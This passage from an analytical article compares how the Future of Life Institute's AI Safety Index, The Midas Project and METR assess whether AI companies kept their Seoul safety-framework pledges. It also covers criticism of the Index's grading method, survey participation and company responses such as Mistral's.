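| OpenAI | Yes | Before December 2024 | D− | C | C+ | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | Yes | Before December 2024 | D− | D+ | C+ | C |
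| Meta | Yes | February 2025 | F | D+ | D+ | C− |
| xAI | Yes | Draft February 2025, final August 2025 | F | D+ | D+ | D |
| Z.ai (Zhipu AI) | Yes | None by June 2026 | F | F | D− | D− |
| Mistral | Yes | None by June 2026 | – | – | – | F |
| DeepSeek | No | None by June 2026 | – | F | F | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | No | None by June 2026 | – | – | F | D− |

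## Criticism of the method and the companies' responses

The July 2026 grades for Safety Frameworks did not show which companies had broken a promise made at Seoul. Z.ai, which had promised a framework there, had a D−, the same grade as Alibaba Cloud, which had not. Mistral, which had also promised one, had an F.

### Broken promises and promises never made

The problem was clearest in July 2025, when Zhipu AI and DeepSeek both scored 0 even though only Zhipu AI had signed the pledge. The Future of Life Institute could reply that the panel was grading protection against catastrophic risk, and that a missing framework protects nobody, whether or not the company had promised one. The institute also mentioned Zhipu AI's broken promise in the text below the scores, but someone who looked only at the scorecard would have seen an F for both companies.

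In December 2025 Z.ai, which had signed the pledges but broken its promise, scored 0.33 more than DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud, though reviewers had reasons for this other than its signature. By July 2026, companies without a framework received some credit for signing safety commitments, so a company that signs and does nothing can get a better grade than one that never signed.

Giving companies a little credit for signing is reasonable before the deadline, because a public promise gives outsiders something to hold them to, but it is much harder to defend a year later. The credit is small, though (0.33 in this domain adds less than 0.06 to the overall score), and Mistral signed and still received an F.

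### Keeping the pledge and still getting a D+

Meta published its safety framework by the Paris deadline but received a D+ five months later, because the panel grades a framework's quality as well as its existence. Checking only that a framework exists would not be enough, since the Seoul pledge sets out what it should contain and someone has to judge whether it meets those terms. However, the panel's standard has been stricter than the pledge since the first edition.

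John McDermid, who directs the University of York's Centre for Assuring Autonomy, found the low grades of December 2024 unsurprising, according to the university's *CfAA Director responds to review of AI safety practices* (2024). His reasons were that the models are very complex and that the frameworks rely on testing a model after building it instead of designing it to be safe. In November 2024 he had attended a conference in Berkeley, led by the UK AI Safety Institute, on companies' progress with the Seoul commitments.

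McDermid was comparing AI with industries such as aviation. Engineers there use several layers of protection, so that no single failure can kill anyone, and they prefer controls they can verify to controls that depend on a person watching. He thinks AI that controls physical systems needs something similar. His own centre had presented such an approach in Berkeley, so he has a stake in the idea. He considers testing for broad harms the only realistic method at present for chatbots and other general-purpose online tools, and he calls it an open research question whether "design for safety" could work for them.

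If McDermid is right, the low grades partly reflect the state of the field. The pledge consists largely of testing models and adding safeguards, so a company could carry it out faithfully and still fall well short of what a safety engineer would want.

### Trackers that ask about Seoul directly

The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog nonprofit, published a report card on the pledge itself on 19 February 2025, eight days after the Paris summit ended. The nonprofit checked whether each of the sixteen original signatories had publicly fulfilled every component of the commitment by 10 February. Ten had not, including Meta, xAI and Mistral. Six companies got an F, and the highest grade was Anthropic's B−.

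By that count, six companies had done everything they promised. None of them got more than a B−, so The Midas Project was also grading quality, and it criticised all the companies' risk thresholds as vague. If none of these six was among the six companies that got an F, which seems safe to assume, another four had partly kept their promises. The Index has no equivalent count, and it left out nine of the sixteen companies.

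The two report cards differ most on Meta. The Midas Project judged that Meta had published a framework but had not delivered everything it promised. FLI's panel rated Meta equal to Google DeepMind in July 2025. The Midas Project didn't specify in its press release which component Meta had missed. It also didn't mention xAI's draft framework, whose file name is dated one day after the press release.

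METR lists the companies that have published a framework and notes which of nine common elements each document contains, but unlike the Index, it gives no grades. The December 2025 version of its list has twelve companies, all Seoul signatories. Ten were among the original sixteen, and the other two, Magic and Nvidia, joined later. The eight signatories missing from the list are 01.ai, IBM, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI.

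METR's count is more generous than The Midas Project's because it ignores the deadline. xAI is on the list with a framework that it finished six months late. A company can also get onto the list without including the most important parts of the pledge. Three of METR's elements correspond closely to commitments II and IV:

- thresholds for dangerous capabilities;
- conditions for halting deployment;
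- conditions for halting development.

Only six of the twelve frameworks have all three: those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42 and Microsoft. Cohere's has none. This is the best argument for judging quality as the panel does, since Cohere and Anthropic would look equal in a simple list of published documents.

The table compares METR's findings with the panel's scores from the same month. METR doesn't add up the elements itself.

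| Company | METR: elements present (of 9) | METR: conditions for halting development | Index: Safety Frameworks, December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 9 | Yes | 2.65 (C+) |
| OpenAI | 9 | Yes | 2.55 (C+) |
| Google DeepMind | 9 | Yes | 2.45 (C+) |
| Meta | 9 | Yes | 1.62 (D+) |
| xAI | 6 | No | 1.50 (D+) |
| Z.ai | No framework listed | – | 0.88 (D−) |

Meta's framework has every element that METR found in Anthropic's, yet the panel scored it a full grade lower. These judgements are compatible, because METR records whether an element is present and the panel considers whether it would work. The scores for Meta and xAI are harder to reconcile with METR's findings. They are only 0.12 apart, but according to METR, xAI's framework has no conditions for halting development. Halting development is part of the pause promised at Seoul, so the gap should be wider if the scores are meant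 to reflect whether companies kept their promises.

### Comparing one edition with another

FLI says it has kept its indicators largely stable so that readers can follow each company over time. That is true of the Safety Frameworks domain, which has had the same four indicators in every edition since July 2025. But the first edition, from December 2024, is a poor baseline because the domain then had eight indicators, including one for conditional pauses. Pauses no longer have their own indicator, so it is harder to see a company's record on the strongest promise in the Seoul text.

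Other domains have changed more. In December 2025 the Future of Life Institute dropped two indicators on how well models resist attack, because it could not repeat those tests on new models. It also moved lobbying from Governance and Accountability to Information Sharing, which contains the Seoul indicator. In July 2026 it added indicators on military use and on major safety incidents.

Changes in the list of companies matter less. Because the grading scale is absolute, adding Mistral didn't push anyone else up or down.

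New reviewers are a more serious concern, but it is possible to estimate how much they could have mattered in one case. Anthropic's score rose from 2.15 to 2.65 in December 2025 for an unchanged framework. All six reviewers from July had stayed on, and two more had joined them. Suppose all eight graded Anthropic's framework in December and the original six repeated their July grades. The average grade $x$ from the two newcomers would then have to satisfy:

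$$\frac{6 \times 2.15 + 2x}{8} = 2.65, \quad \text{so} \quad x = 4.15$$

The newcomers would have needed to average between an A and an A+, which is hard to reconcile with the panel's complaints about vague thresholds and weak oversight. Even if only four of the original reviewers had graded this domain, the newcomers would have needed to average 3.65, almost an A−. More likely, some of the original reviewers raised their own grades after seeing how Anthropic had applied its framework, or different members of the panel graded the domain. Outsiders can't check these explanations without the individual grades.

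### Claims FLI can't verify

FLI's inability to verify what companies report matters less for the Seoul promise to publish a safety framework than for some others, because anyone can search for a published framework. In the autumn 2025 survey, Z.ai told FLI that it had published its framework and was implementing it. FLI searched online, didn't find the framework, and said so in the grading sheet. Z.ai may have meant a document that is hard to find or not in English, and FLI had warned in July 2025 that language barriers could affect its research.

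It is much harder to check whether companies carry out their frameworks. Anthropic and xAI both told FLI that most of the policies and safeguards in their frameworks were fully in operation, and FLI could only pass this on to the reviewers. The grading sheet may therefore not distinguish a company that follows its framework from one that only says it does. xAI's claim fits poorly with the Index's next edition, in which reviewers found that the company's framework did not link breaching a threshold to any decision about deployment.

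FLI also concedes that letting each reviewer decide how to weigh the evidence may make grades inconsistent. Fixed weights would make grades easier to reproduce, but someone would have to choose them. SaferAI's weights, for example, seem to count pausing too little for a test of the Seoul pledge.

### Western standards and Chinese companies

In July 2025 FLI called its own method "rather Western-centric". The Index rewards companies for regulating themselves and publishing what they do. Both are less common in China, where companies already had to follow government rules on generative AI. This could unfairly lower the grades of DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud. The objection is weaker for Zhipu AI, which signed the same Seoul pledges as its Western competitors and agreed to publish a framework.

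The Future of Life Institute responded in December 2025 by adding a summary of Chinese regulation to the grading sheets, and reviewers praised several practices that Chinese law requires, such as labelling AI-generated content. This made the Index fairer as a measure of safety but less useful as a measure of kept promises, because credit for obeying the law can hide a company's failure to keep a voluntary pledge. In July 2026 the institute wrote that the ratings of Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek largely reflected China's regulatory environment.

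### An advocate choosing the graders

Axios raised a broader objection in its coverage of the July 2026 edition, noting that FLI has long called for aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk and that several panel members share its concerns. It named Stuart Russell, David Krueger and Tegan Maharaj, who have served on every panel. FLI's president, Max Tegmark, invited the first panel. FLI has also become more active politically, launching a multimillion-dollar campaign for AI regulation in early 2026.

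In FLI's favour, it publishes the evidence behind the grades, with links to the original documents, so anyone can look for omissions. The reviewers also have reputations to protect. Russell, for example, co-wrote the standard AI textbook. Screening reviewers for conflicts of interest makes financial ties to the companies less likely, but it doesn't prevent them from having similar opinions about AI risk.

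A panel of worried experts would probably grade every company harshly, without changing the order very much. Favouring companies that agree with FLI would be a bigger problem, and the indicator on endorsing FLI's own open letter about superintelligence could allow this. In December 2025, Z.ai was the only one of the eight companies whose chief executive had signed the letter. That may have helped Z.ai score higher in Information Sharing than Meta, where nobody had signed, although Meta's lobbying could easily explain the difference. It is still odd that a company could fail to keep a pledge to two governments and then gain credit for endorsing a statement by the organisation that runs the Index.

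The objection is weak on the narrower question of which companies published a framework. METR doesn't rely on FLI's panel, and as of December 2025 METR and FLI agreed on whether each company in the Index had published one.

### Who answered the survey

| Edition | Answered | Did not answer |
|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | x.AI, Zhipu AI | Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta (sent links to public material); OpenAI (declined) |
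| July 2025 | OpenAI, xAI, Zhipu AI | Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, DeepSeek |
| December 2025 | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI, Z.ai | Meta, DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud |
| July 2026 | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Z.ai | xAI, DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud, Mistral |

The number of companies answering the survey rose from two of six to five of nine. Tegmark told Axios that the survey was affecting discussions inside companies and that the response "shows that they care". That may be true, but answering the survey is weak evidence that a company will keep its Seoul pledge. Z.ai is the only company that has answered all four times, and it still hasn't published its framework.

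The effect of not engaging on grades was easiest to calculate in the first edition, when the Future of Life Institute had a fixed penalty for it. Without that penalty, OpenAI's overall score would have been just under 1.4 instead of 1.32, and its grade would still have been a D+.

In later editions, taking part in the survey was one indicator among several in Information Sharing, with no fixed value. It can't have counted for much in July 2025, because OpenAI answered and Google DeepMind did not, yet both scored 3.0 in that domain. Zhipu AI answered and Meta did not, and both scored 1.0. Anthropic had the highest score, 3.7, without answering. In July 2026, overall grades did not consistently follow participation. Meta answered for the first time and rose from a D− to a D+, and xAI stopped answering and fell from a C to a D, but Z.ai answered and also fell, from a C− to a D.

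Survey answers can also affect other domains by giving reviewers evidence they would not otherwise have. For example, Google DeepMind shared details of its whistleblowing policy, one of the survey's main topics, before the December 2025 edition. Its governance grade rose from a D to a C−. The new information probably helped, but FLI had also just moved lobbying out of that domain, and reviewers had marked the company down for lobbying in July.

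A company that discloses more can also draw criticism that more secretive companies avoid. In 2026 OpenAI was the only company to disclose how its external testing related to its internal use of new models. It said outsiders had finished testing only after a period of broad use inside the company. FLI then advised OpenAI to assess the risks before broad internal use.

### What companies said about their grades

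Press coverage of the Index has focused more on general safety standards than on the Seoul pledges, as in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *AI companies’ safety practices fail to meet global standards, study shows* (2025). In *It’s ‘kind of jarring’*, Kulp (2025) interviewed Tegmark about the December 2025 grades but didn't quote any company or mention the pledges.

Mistral was the only company whose response to the grades appeared in the July 2026 Axios report. It said FLI's approach penalises open models, whose weights anyone can download. Mistral argued that its customers can add the safety controls they need, and that open models are a check on a few companies deciding in private what is safe for everyone.

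The complaint has some basis. In July 2025 reviewers marked down Meta, Zhipu AI and DeepSeek under Current Harms for releasing their models' weights, because people can then strip out the safeguards. Reviewers have also recognised advantages of openness, such as better privacy for people who run a model on their own computers. In the first edition they accepted that Meta's approach might reduce the concentration of power, which is close to Mistral's argument.

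But openness doesn't explain why Mistral has no safety framework, since Meta had released the weights of its Llama models and still published a framework before the deadline. In its statement to Axios, Mistral didn't mention the framework it had promised at Seoul.
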